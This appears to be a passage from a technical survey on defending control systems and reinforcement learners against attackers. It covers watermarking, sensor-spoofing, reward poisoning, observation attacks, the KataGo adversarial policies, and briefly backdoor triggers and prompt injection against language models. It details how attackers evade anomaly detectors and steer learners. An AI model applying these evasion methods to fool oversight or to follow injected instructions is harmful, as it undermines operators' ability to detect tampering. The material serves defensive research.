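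The controller in Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, doesn't have a model either. It has learned only an estimate of each action's long-run value in each state. At every step it checks this estimate against the reward it receives plus the discounted value of the next state. Chance makes individual comparisons differ, but a persistent average difference suggests that the readings are false. The method is sure to work, given enough data, when

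$$\Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\,\bar\epsilon.$$

Here $\Phi_{\min}$ is the smallest error in value that the attacker's faulty model causes for any state and action, $\bar\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the controller's error, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Rani and Franceschetti call this an "information advantage". If the attacker interferes only a fraction $\nu$ of the time, $\nu\,\Phi_{\min}$ replaces $\Phi_{\min}$, so the controller needs more accurate estimates to detect the attack.

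They also prove that the controller's learning time must grow in proportion to the attacker's. In simulations of a random walk over 11 positions, with 1,000 trials for each pair of learning times, a straight line separated the pairs where the controller usually won from those where it usually lost. The controller can't secure the system by learning once and stopping, because an attacker who keeps eavesdropping will eventually catch up.

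An attacker who controls only the actuator might learn more slowly. While watching an untampered system, the attacker sees only the effects of the commands the controller gives. If the policy is deterministic, the attacker sees one action per state and learns nothing about possible substitutes. To find out whether a substitute is invisible, the attacker would have to try it, and each trial of a visible one would give the controller some evidence of tampering.

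## Secret signals in control systems whose model the attacker knows

Santi and colleagues' controller can trust its sensors. If an attacker can falsify the readings, a controller can add a small, secret random signal to its commands and check whether the readings respond to it.

### A feedback loop and its alarm

Suppose that a controller keeps a tank of liquid at a fixed temperature. At each step a sensor reports the temperature, the controller sends a command to the heater, and the next temperature depends on the current one, the command and random disturbances. This cycle is a feedback loop, and engineers call the tank and heater the plant. If $x[t]$ is the difference from the target temperature and $u[t]$ is the command, a simple model of the plant is

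$$x[t+1] = a\,x[t] + b\,u[t] + w[t+1],$$

where $w$ is random noise. If the controller uses the rule $u[t] = f\,x[t]$, each step leaves a fraction $a+bf$ of the difference and adds new noise. This fraction is the closed-loop coefficient.

An anomaly detector uses the same model to predict each reading. It subtracts the prediction from the reading to get a residual, and raises an alarm if the residuals are larger than noise alone should produce.

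An attacker who controls the sensor and knows the model and the controller's rule can defeat this detector without observing the tank. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) explain in *Dynamic Watermarking* that the attacker can simulate a tank, generate noise with the right distribution, and report the simulated temperatures. The controller's commands depend only on those reports, so the attacker can calculate the commands too. The omniscient attacker in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* knows all this and the alarm threshold.

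Designers assume the attacker knows the model partly because insiders do. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Weerakkody and Sinopoli, 2019) describes an insider who used detailed knowledge of a waste system in Queensland to release millions of litres of sewage in 2000. Outsiders can also work out the model. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ye, Esnaola and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern plants collect large historical data sets, from which attackers, like operators, can build a statistical model.

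Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025) also treat the assumption as a simplification in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*. They calculate the worst stealthy attack on a controller whose policy is fixed and known, then design a controller that minimizes the harm from such attacks. Their design needs no secret, but the controller must still see the true state.

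Some attackers don't need a model of the system. Before each attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Stuxnet worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it damaged the machines. Encrypting the readings doesn't stop every kind of falsification. In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach*, Weerakkody and Sinopoli (2017) give the example of an attacker who heats or cools a temperature sensor, which then sends a wrong reading with valid encryption.

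### Checking for a watermark

Passive detectors only analyse incoming data. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, shows that these detectors can fail against attackers who know the model and have access to some of the plant's inputs and outputs. An active detector changes the plant's behaviour and checks the response.

Mo and Sinopoli proposed physical watermarking in 2009 to detect replayed sensor readings. The controller adds a secret random number $e[t]$, the watermark, to each command. The plant responds to the watermark, so genuine readings contain a trace of the current one, while a recording contains only traces of old ones.

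Take a loop with a closed-loop coefficient of 0.5, $b = 1$, a noise variance of 1 and a watermark variance of 0.25. The temperature should follow

$$x[t+1] = 0.5\,x[t] + e[t] + w[t+1].$$

If $z[t]$ is the reported temperature, the controller calculates $r[t+1] = z[t+1] - 0.5\,z[t]$, the part of the new reading that the previous one doesn't explain. It then fits the response to the watermark:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_t e[t]\,r[t+1]}{\sum_t e[t]^2}.$$

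In normal operation the response averages 1, because a watermark of one unit moves the temperature by one unit. During a replay it averages 0, because the recorded noise and watermarks are unrelated to the current watermark. After 64 steps the standard error is $1/\sqrt{64 \times 0.25} = 0.25$ in normal operation and about 0.28 during a replay, because the old watermarks act as extra noise.

A controller that raises an alarm when the fitted response is below 0.5 would then give a false alarm about 2 percent of the time and miss a replay about 4 percent of the time. After 256 steps, both rates would be below 0.02 percent.

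The watermark makes the temperature less steady, raising its variance from $1/(1-0.5^2) \approx 1.33$ to $1.25/(1-0.5^2) \approx 1.67$, an increase of 25 percent. A watermark with a variance of 0.05 would raise the temperature's variance by only 5 percent, but the controller would need 320 steps instead of 64 to reach the same standard error in normal operation.

Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, look for the best balance between control performance and detection when the controller doesn't know the plant's parameters. Their algorithm learns the parameters while the plant runs, and they prove that its watermark converges to the optimal one. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) describes adding the watermark only periodically, which also reduces the loss of control performance, but an attack that starts just after a watermarked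 period can go unnoticed until the next one.

### Why the distribution can be public

Satchidanandan and Kumar make the watermark's distribution public and hide only the numbers drawn from it. Their controller checks two averages. In the example, the average of $r^2$ should be 1.25, the combined variance of the noise and the watermark. The average of $(r-e)^2$, where $e$ is the watermark the controller added, should be 1, the variance of the noise alone.

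An attacker who knows the distribution but not the draws can choose the variance of the simulated noise to pass either check, but not both:

| Source of the readings | Average of $r^2$ | Average of $(r-e)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Real tank | 1.25 | 1 |
| Simulation with noise variance 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Simulation with noise variance 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Simulation that includes leaked draws | 1.25 | 1 |

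The two simulations without the draws fail because subtracting a watermark that isn't in the readings adds variance instead of removing it.

The attacker might try to do better by using the real readings, which contain the sum of the watermark and the noise. Suppose it passes on a fraction $c$ of this sum and adds fake noise with variance $q$. The averages are then

$$1.25c^2 + q \quad\text{and}\quad 1.25c^2 + q - 0.5c + 0.25.$$

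They are both correct only if $c = 1$ and $q = 0$, which means reporting the truth. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove more generally that if a false sensor passes both checks in the long run, the distortion it adds must have zero average power, no matter how it chooses its readings. If the plant is stable even without control, its long-run performance is then as good as the readings indicate.

This guarantee covers long-run averages, so, like Santi and colleagues' detection theorem, it doesn't rule out a short, damaging attack. It also requires an honest actuator.

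The draws must stay secret because an attacker who has them can add them to the simulation and pass both checks, as the last row of the table shows. Revealing old draws is harmless once their effects have faded, but the attacker must not learn a draw before reporting the readings it affects.

How well a watermark works depends on what the attacker knows, can observe, and can change. *Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems* classifies attackers by these three things. An attacker who can read the commands can find the watermark even if nobody leaks it, by subtracting the command that the controller's rule would have given. Satchidanandan and Kumar have the actuator add the watermark, so that it isn't sent over the network.

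An attacker who also controls the heater can get past the watermark another way, by adding heat, using the model to calculate the effect on the temperature, and subtracting that effect from the true readings. The watermark's trace stays in the readings, so the checks pass. Griffioen and colleagues therefore warn that watermarking can fail against attackers who know the model. The defender then needs either a sensor that the attacker can't falsify or a part of the plant that the attacker can't model.

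### Exposing false sensors with trusted ones

*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* assumes that some sensors are safe. Its example is a drone whose satellite positioning and LiDAR, a laser rangefinder, may be false, while its motion sensor and barometer are trustworthy. The method has three parts:

1. The defender uses the trusted readings and the known limits on noise to calculate all the states that the drone could be in. It represents them as a zonotope, a shape that a computer can update cheaply.
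2. From this set, it calculates the possible readings of each suspicious sensor. A reading outside that range proves that the sensor is false.
3. It adds small "exposure inputs" to the commands, which it chooses to move the drone away from where an attacker's simulation would put it.

As long as the noise stays within its assumed limits, an honest sensor never triggers the alarm.

The exposure inputs disturb the flight, so the researchers first calculated how large they need to be. They calculated that, in the simulation, a limit below 1.47 metres per second squared would be too low to guarantee that the true and false readings would separate, and a limit above 2.94 would be enough. They chose 2, which falls between these values and so carries no guarantee.

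They simulated two strengths of attack, both of which pushed the drone off course without triggering an ordinary detector. The new method had 50 steps of a tenth of a second to find the false sensors:

| Attack strength | Satellite positioning exposed | LiDAR exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Step 17 | Step 46 |
| 0.9 | Step 7 | Step 14 |

The weaker attack on the LiDAR went undetected for nearly all of the 50 steps, so an even weaker one might have escaped detection. The researchers didn't report a run that compared the sensors without adding exposure inputs, so it isn't clear how much the inputs helped. The stronger attack may have been easier to detect because its readings were further from the truth.

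The defender also calculates the exposure inputs rather than drawing them at random. The attacker in this model uses the drone's ordinary control rule to predict its commands. An attacker who knew how the defender calculates exposure inputs could try to predict them too, although they depend partly on the trusted sensors' readings. Adding a random component would make them harder to predict.

### How long a secret model lasts

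A defender without a trusted sensor might try to keep the plant's parameters secret. *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) studies how quickly an attacker can learn them. As in Rangi and colleagues' later paper, the attacker watches for $L$ steps to estimate $a$, then takes over.

An error in the estimate $\hat a$ raises the variance of the residuals from $\sigma^2$ to

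$$\sigma^2 + (\hat a - a)^2 P,$$

where $P$ is the average square of the fake readings. The controller can detect the attacker by this extra variance.

Suppose that the controller tolerates a difference of up to $\delta$ from the expected variance. Khojasteh and colleagues prove that, over a long enough test, an attacker using ordinary least squares goes undetected with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{2}{(1+\delta/P)^{L/2}}.$$

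In the tank example without a watermark, $P$ is about 1.33. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the attacker must watch for about 83 steps to have at least a 90 percent chance of success. At the drone's rate of ten steps a second, that is about eight seconds. A real plant with many unknown parameters would take longer to learn. In one of the researchers' simulations, though, an attacker who watched for only eight steps succeeded more often than one who replayed a 20-step recording.

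A more sensitive detector shortens the time an attacker can stay hidden but doesn't eliminate it. After $L$ steps, the typical squared error in $\hat a$ is about $\sigma^2/(LP)$, which adds about $\sigma^2/L$ to the variance of the residuals. Rangi and colleagues' formula implies that even the best sequential test needs about $2L\ln(1/\epsilon)$ steps to detect this, where $\epsilon$ sets the order of the error rates. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, an attacker who has watched for 1,000 steps would stay hidden for about 9,200 steps.

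Khojasteh and colleagues tried to slow the attacker's learning by adding strong random signals to the controller's commands, and in their simulations the attacker succeeded less often. But they warn that strong noise can also speed up learning, because the attacker can learn more about a plant's dynamics when the plant moves more. In the tank example these effects roughly cancel, since more variation in temperature makes an error in $\hat a$ easier to see but also makes the attacker's estimate more accurate. Random signals are therefore not a reliable way to slow the attacker down.

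Khojasteh and colleagues' theorem covers signals that make the plant steadier, for example by cancelling part of its predictable movement. The attacker then has less to learn from, so the theorem's upper bound on its chance of success is lower. In their numerical example, the attacker did succeed less often, but the control cost was higher. The defender's aims therefore conflict, because a steadier plant is harder to learn, but a plant that moves more makes it easier to expose an attacker who has learned it imperfectly.

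Exposing the attacker by moving the plant also takes energy. Rangi and colleagues prove that, for a given error in the attacker's model and under a condition on the control policy, halving the detection time at least doubles the minimum average energy of the commands. The controller doesn't know when an attack will start, so it has to keep using that energy.

### Changing the plant faster than anyone can learn it

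Weerakkody and Sinopoli instead propose adding a small system whose behaviour keeps changing. It could be a circuit with variable resistors that responds to the main plant, or a system that uses the plant's waste heat. The attacker can read and falsify every signal, and knows the original plant and the probability distribution of the changes, but not the actual changes.

Suppose the tank should be at 20 degrees, and a second sensor multiplies its temperature by a random number $c$, which the defender redraws at every step. The number $c$ has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. An attacker heats the tank to 50 degrees while making the ordinary sensor report 20. To be consistent with that false reading, the second sensor should report $20c$, give or take about one degree of noise. If the attacker assumes $c$ is 1, its false reading for the second sensor is typically wrong by 6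 degrees.

The flaw in this simple version is that the attacker can see the second sensor's true reading, which is about $50c$, and divide it by 50 to get $c$ to within about 0.02. The false reading is then wrong by only 0.4 degrees. A real design would change many parameters at once so that one reading couldn't reveal them all, but Griffioen and colleagues acknowledge that the sensor readings still reveal some information.

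Griffioen and colleagues therefore add a second random term that is close to zero when the plant is running normally but large when it isn't. If this term were typically 100 degrees when the tank is at 50, the attacker's estimate of $c$ would be wrong by about 2, which is much worse than assuming an average value. The defender can still check the false reading, because the extra term should be almost zero at the reported 20 degrees. They prove that as the extra term grows, the information these readings give the attacker about the changing parameters approaches zero.

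The added system needs its own hardware and sensors but doesn't worsen control of the main plant, because the controller ignores the added sensors when choosing commands. Weerakkody and Sinopoli prove that, for the same reason, the commands reveal nothing about the secret parameters.

Another of Griffioen and colleagues' designs switches the plant itself between several modes. The attacker may know every mode but not the order in which the defender uses them. The defender can use this to detect an attack and identify which sensors are giving false readings, but some modes may control the plant less well.

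The control room and the plant must agree on each parameter change, but an attacker who reads every signal would see any changes sent over the network. Both ends therefore generate the changes from the same secret seed, as the perimeter robots did for their turns. Changing the parameters less often would be easier, but it would give the attacker more time to learn each set.

### Three tests for a secret

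Kerckhoffs wanted a key that an army could change at will. For a control system, we can ask whether an attacker could infer the secret from the plant's operation, whether the owner could replace it, and whether anyone would notice a leak:

| Secret | Can an attacker infer it from operation? | Can the owner replace it? | Would a leak be noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plant parameters | Yes, from commands and readings | Only by altering the plant | No |
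| Current watermark draw | Yes, if the attacker sees the command; otherwise only roughly | Yes, at every step | No |
| Parameters of the changing system | Partly, from its sensors | Yes, at every step | No |
| Seed for the random numbers | Not in practice, if the generator is cryptographically secure | Yes, at both ends | Not until the owner changes it |

Fixed parameters are the weakest secret because an attacker can learn them by watching the system and the owner can't easily change them. Hiding them still delays the attacker, but the owner can't know how much of that delay has already passed.

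The watermark draws are much safer from an attacker who sees only the readings. In the tank example, each true reading reveals the sum of a watermark with variance 0.25 and noise with variance 1, so the attacker's best guess accounts for only a fifth of the watermark's variance. A leaked draw is also useful only briefly, whereas a leaked seed reveals all the later draws until the owner replaces it. An actuator doesn't need a seed if it draws its watermark from a physical source of noise and checks the readings itself.

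A leak causes no alarm by itself because an attacker who has the secret can forge readings that pass the checks. The owner should therefore replace the seed regularly, without waiting for evidence of a leak. Replacing it can also reveal an earlier theft, because any readings the attacker continues to forge with the old seed will contain the wrong watermark. In the tank example, the fitted response then falls from 1 to 0, and the controller would usually detect the attack within about 64 steps.

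## Reinforcement learners facing an attacker with full access

Most of the controllers discussed so far follow rules that engineers derived from a model, but a reinforcement learner finds its own policy by trying actions and seeing which ones lead to high rewards. During training, an attacker can feed the learner false experience that teaches it a bad policy. The attacker can also interfere once the policy is in use, when it is usually fixed, by supplying false readings that make a good policy do harm.

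Some attacks span both training and deployment. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), an attacker adds a visual trigger to a small fraction of a mobile robot's training data. The attacker wants the robot to behave normally until the trigger appears in its camera view, and then to do what the attacker chose.

### Four ways to interfere

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, list four things an attacker can change at each step. In the warehouse they might look like this:

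| Attack | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The real situation | An intruder pushes the robot into the other room |
| Observation | What the learner perceives | A sensor reports the wrong room |
| Action | What the learner does | The motors carry out a different command |
| Reward | What the learner seems to have earned | The robot receives a false score for its patrol |

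A false reward can't change the behaviour of a policy that has stopped learning, so reward attacks mainly threaten training. The other three kinds of attack can do damage during training or after it. In McMahan and colleagues' model, the attacker can make only certain changes at each step, because some are physically impossible and others would raise suspicion.

### Why a fixed policy is easy to attack

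Suppose that an attacker knows the warehouse robot's policy and the environment model, and can choose which room the robot thinks it is in. Because the policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the robot as part of the environment. If the true state is $s$ and the attacker reports $\tilde s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

$$\tilde T(s'\mid s,\tilde s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid \tilde s)\,T(s'\mid s,a).$$

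The attacker's problem is another MDP. Its states are the true states, its actions are the false reports, and its reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed.

The robot's policy is to stay in the north room and to cross from the south room. Whenever the sensor reports "south", the robot tries to leave whichever room it is in and earns nothing for that step. The best attack is therefore to report "south" at every step, even though many of those reports are true. The robot earns zero over the whole shift, instead of the 26.7 expected from a start in the south room.

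McMahan and colleagues extend this to all four kinds of attack by dividing each step into four parts and letting the attacker act in each. If the rewards take a limited number of values, the resulting MDP is only polynomially larger than the original. An attacker who knows the policy and the environment can therefore find the best attack efficiently, with the same planning methods the owner used to find the policy.

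Partial knowledge can be enough to set up the calculation. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) describes an attacker who knows a self-driving car's modes, such as lane keeping, decelerating and stopped, but not the details of the vision models that switch the car between modes. The attacker estimates the probability that each manipulation works and assumes that the car otherwise behaves as usual, which again gives an MDP.

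The best attack can depend on weaknesses elsewhere in the system. Suppose the attacker wants the car to stop, and can try to push it from lane keeping into either decelerating or parking. If a stop is easier to force from the decelerating mode, the attacker should aim for that mode first, even if lane keeping doesn't use the sensors that make that mode vulnerable. Choi and colleagues leave the defence to future work.

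### Choosing a policy with the attack in mind

The defender chooses a policy knowing that the attacker will respond to it, so this is a Stackelberg game like the one the airport police face. How hard the game is to solve depends on what the attacker can change.

If the learner sees the true state and the attacker can't falsify it, the defender can work backwards from the last step. Take an attacker who replaces actions and wants the defender's reward to be as low as possible. Let $B(s,a)$ be the actions that the attacker can substitute for $a$ in state $s$. The best value the defender can guarantee from step $h$ onwards is

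$$V_h(s)=\max_a\ \min_{a'\in B(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a')+\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a')\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

McMahan and colleagues prove that this kind of calculation takes polynomial time for a task of fixed length. Randomising the policy doesn't help, because the attacker sees the result of each random draw. If the attacker can substitute any action for any other, the choice of policy makes no difference.

When the attacker can falsify observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard. The learner can't be sure which state it is in, so the best action may depend on everything that has happened so far.

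The warehouse robot shows how much memory can matter. Suppose it knows that it starts in the south room and that an attacker controls every later reading. It can ignore the readings, try to cross once, and then stay wherever it is. It reaches the north room nine times out of ten, so its expected reward is

$$0.9\,(0.9\times 30+0.1\times 10)=25.2.$$

A robot that acts only on its latest sensor reading can't follow this plan. It can guarantee at most about 14.6, by trying to change rooms with probability about 0.12 at every step, whatever the reading.

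McMahan and colleagues tested their method on a ten-by-ten grid containing lava. The agent had 20 steps to cross the grid, and the attacker could interfere only in two corner regions. The ordinary optimal policy earned 3 without an attack, −100 when the attacker falsified its observations, and −160 when the attacker replaced its actions. The defensive policy still earned 3 because it could take an equally short, safe route between the two regions. If every route had crossed a vulnerable region, the agent could only have limited the damage.

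For larger problems, designers often train the learner against a simulated attacker instead of solving the game. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) does this for attackers who can shift an observation by a limited amount. The strongest attackers in its tests know the learner's estimates of how good each action is. The threat model excludes larger changes, such as altering the content of an image.

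### Policies that false rewards can't teach

An attacker who corrupts training may want the learner to adopt a particular policy. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) work out when an attacker can achieve this if they know the whole environment, see every step, and can replace the rewards the learner receives. They measure the size of the attack as the total difference between the true and false rewards.

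The setting is a linear MDP, in which each state-action pair has a list of features $\phi(s,a)$. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, $\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta$, and the transition probabilities are also linear in them. The learner is "no-regret", meaning its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero as training continues.

The attacker has a target policy $\pi^\dagger$. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the environment attackable if the attacker can make any such learner follow the target in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes $T$. To test for this, they look for false weights $\theta^\dagger$ that make the target's actions look best by the widest possible margin $\epsilon$. Leaving out the index for the stage of the episode, they solve

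$$\begin{aligned}
\epsilon^*=\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon \quad \text{subject to}\quad & Q^\dagger(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ Q^\dagger(s,a)+\epsilon,\\
& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta^\dagger=\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta,
\end{aligned}$$

for every state $s$ that the target policy visits and every other action $a$, with a limit on the size of $\theta^\dagger$. Here $Q^\dagger$ is the long-run value of an action under the false rewards. The theorem states that the environment is attackable if and only if $\epsilon^*>0$.

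The second constraint leaves the rewards for the target's actions unchanged, so the attacker has to tamper only when the learner does something else. A no-regret learner does that less and less often, because the alternatives seem worse by at least $\epsilon^*$, so the total tampering stays small. If $\epsilon^*$ is zero or negative, there is at least one standard learning algorithm, with no special defences, for which any attack of this kind that steers it to the target requires total tampering that grows in proportion to $T$.

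For example, suppose the warehouse robot is learning which of three schedules to follow. It can spend the whole night in the north room, with features (1, 0), the whole night in the south room, with features (0, 1), or half the night in each, with features (½, ½). If the weights are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, these schedules earn $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $(\theta_1+\theta_2)/2$, respectively. An average can't exceed the larger of its two parts, so the attacker can't teach a learner confined to linear rewards to strictly prefer splitting the night. The attacker can at most create a tie by making the weights equal, which gives $\epsilon^*=0$.

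That protects the robot only against this target. Suppose the true rewards are 0.9 for the north room, 0.3 for the south room and 0.6 for splitting. An attacker who wants the robot in the south room can keep that room's reward at 0.3 and report 0 for the north room and 0.15 for splitting. These false rewards are linear in the features, and they make the south room best by 0.15. The robot then loses two-thirds of its reward.

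The protection also comes from the robot's assumption that rewards are linear. If the robot kept a separate estimate for each schedule, the attacker could teach it to split the night by reporting rewards of 0 for the other two schedules. But the same assumption would prevent the robot from strictly preferring to split the night even if that really were best, perhaps because it confused burglars.

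Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their criterion on three simulated control tasks. Few realistic tasks are exactly linear, so they used an algorithm that learns a linear approximation of each one. The learning involves chance, so the same task produced some approximations that the criterion classed as vulnerable and others that it classed as robust. They collected 100 of each kind and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes, with targets such as making a running robot go backwards:

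| Task | Classed as vulnerable: learner adopted the target | Classed as robust: learner did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 91% |
| Car climbing a hill | 98% | 88% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The criterion predicted most outcomes correctly, but between 7 and 12 percent of attacks succeeded in cases it classified as robust. It assesses robustness only in the learner's approximation of the task, and the researchers warn that there may be no guarantee for the original task. A designer could use the criterion to choose between approximations, but would have to apply it to every policy an attacker might want to teach the learner.

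### Training that reveals nothing

An attacker who only wants the learner to do badly can hide the true environment even from a learner that knows how the attack works, as in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*.

In the paper's example, an attacker sends probing drones to learn whether a defender has an air-defence system with unlimited resources. Both possibilities are equally likely at first. The defender tosses a coin before the first probe. Depending on the result, it uses air defence against all the probes, borrowing a system if it doesn't have one, or against none of them. The odds stay even however many drones the attacker sends.

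The paper proves a lower bound on the learner's average loss $R$, compared with what it could earn if it knew the true environment:

$$R\ge \epsilon\,P_e.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the learner's smallest possible loss from using any policy other than the best one for the true environment, and $P_e$ is the probability that its best guess about the environment is wrong. With two equally likely environments and uninformative training, $P_e$ is one half, so the learner loses at least $\epsilon/2$ on average. In a numerical example with three states, even the best response to the attack lost 44.3 percent of the value available without the attack.

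The paper contrasts this random attack with deterministic ones, which a learner may be able to reverse. But a learner can reverse a deterministic attack only if different environments look different during training. For example, the defending side could hide just as much by leaving its air defence switched off during every probe. The attack works by making different environments look the same (pooling), and randomising is only one way to do that.

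The result depends on several assumptions. The true environment comes from a short list with known probabilities, and each environment on the list has a different best policy. The attacker controls what the learner sees throughout training, and the learner doesn't correct its policy afterwards.

The last assumption matters a great deal in practice. Suppose the valuable stock is equally likely to be in either room, and an attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the room labels throughout the warehouse robot's training. The attacker can do this without knowing the transition probabilities. The robot learns that one room is worth 3 a step and the other 1, but not which is which. If it receives true labels and rewards once it is in use, however, it can find out by watching either room for one step.

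This doesn't contradict the result on reward poisoning. The attacker in the linear MDP changes only rewards, has to limit its tampering, and wants the learner to adopt one particular policy. The attacker here changes the apparent transitions and succeeds if the learner adopts any policy that does badly.

### What withholding the policy buys

An attacker who doesn't know the policy can look for the best attack by trial and error. McMahan and colleagues show that the number of interactions needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided the attacker can keep interfering with a fixed policy. They don't model the risk of detection during this search.

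In the guarantees proved so far, an attacker who doesn't know the environment model needs more reward corruption than one who does. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an attack that works without the model, and its total corruption grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ episodes, under several conditions on the learner and the data. When the attacker knows the model, the total is proportional to the number of times the learner departs from the target, which for many algorithms grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, the totals over a million episodes are about 32,000 without the model and 1,000 with it. Both become negligible relative to the number of episodes as $T$ grows, so keeping the model secret increases the corruption needed but doesn't prevent the attack.

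Many attackers build a copy of the policy instead of stealing it. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, define a "white-box" attacker as one who knows the policy's structure, parameters and training method. Their "black-box" attacker knows none of these but develops the attack on a substitute policy trained in the same environment. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who has no access to the environment either. This attacker only eavesdrops on the actions and rewards and trains stand-in models on related tasks, but can still do severe damage.

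Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested an attacker whose only information about the victim was 20 recorded runs of safe behaviour. The attack has three steps:

1. From the recordings and its own practice in a matching environment, the attacker learns which states a safe controller avoids, and trains a substitute policy.
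2. It also learns from the recordings how actions change the next reading.
3. While the real controller is running, it looks for a small change to the current reading that would lead the substitute towards an unsafe state, and sends the altered reading to the real controller.

The experiments used three limits on the size of the changes in each of five simulated tasks. In 12 of the 15 cases, this attack caused more safety violations than any other with the same access. In seven of those 12, it also beat attacks that used the victim's own estimates of reward and safety cost. Extra knowledge can't weaken the best possible attack, so the better-informed attacks must have used theirs poorly. This is a reason not to judge a controller safe just because one white-box attack failed.

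The defender could try to mislead the attacker by contaminating the recordings. Fan and colleagues tested five ways of doing this and found that the protection was inconsistent. Training the controller to react less to small changes in its readings reduced the harm, and that defence doesn't rely on secrecy.

Access to hidden information sometimes makes a large difference. In *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues (2021) trained attackers to play board games against a fixed opponent. One attacker saw only the opponent's moves and tried to steer it into positions where it behaved erratically. This attacker won almost no games of Breakthrough, while another that could see the opponent's estimate of its own chances in every position won about 40 percent.

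Keeping a learned policy secret is like keeping a plant's fixed parameters secret, because an attacker can infer something about the policy from the system's behaviour and the owner can replace it only by training another. Secrecy helps most when the attacker has no recordings, no similar environment to practise in, and few chances to experiment.

### Adversarial opponents in Go

An attacker that shares an environment with the victim may need no special powers. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, studies an attacker that influences the victim only through its own moves. The best-known experiments of this kind used the board game Go. Go is a zero-sum game in which both players see the whole board, so a perfect player could publish its policy and lose nothing, but even programs that beat every human are not perfect players.

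In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't read its internal weights. The attacker trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and used that copy to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a second attacker with about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. This attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly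 before it lost the ring. The attacker otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

The attack worked much less well on programs it had not been trained against. It won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, so it depended heavily on access to the victim's network. But one of the researchers, an expert player, studied the game records and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. This player won more than 90 percent of games against a KataGo program run by someone else, and also beat Leela Zero. Keeping a network private gives little protection once someone has found a general weakness in a similar public one.

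Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether Go programs could learn to resist. KataGo's developers had added positions from the known attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues themselves ran nine rounds in which they trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to beat it. They then trained new attackers against the hardened programs:

| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
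|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from known attacks | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Nine rounds of training, new attacker | 81% | 512 | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds of training, final attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |

A third defence, which replaced the network with a vision transformer, also failed to stop the ring attack. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring, with differences that hardly matter to a human player. Hardened versions of KataGo did take more resources to beat, especially when they searched more deeply.

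After nine rounds, the program beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, so a test against known attacks would have made it look safe. Its weakness appeared only when researchers trained a new attacker against the finished program. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly reports that many defences for language models weaken when the attacker adapts to them.

Researchers have since tested language models against adaptive attackers. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads while working for someone else. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that six adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9 percent of the time on average against a defended version of a small model, compared with about 32 percent without the defence. These attackers couldn't see the model's internal workings, so a fully informed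 attacker might succeed more often.

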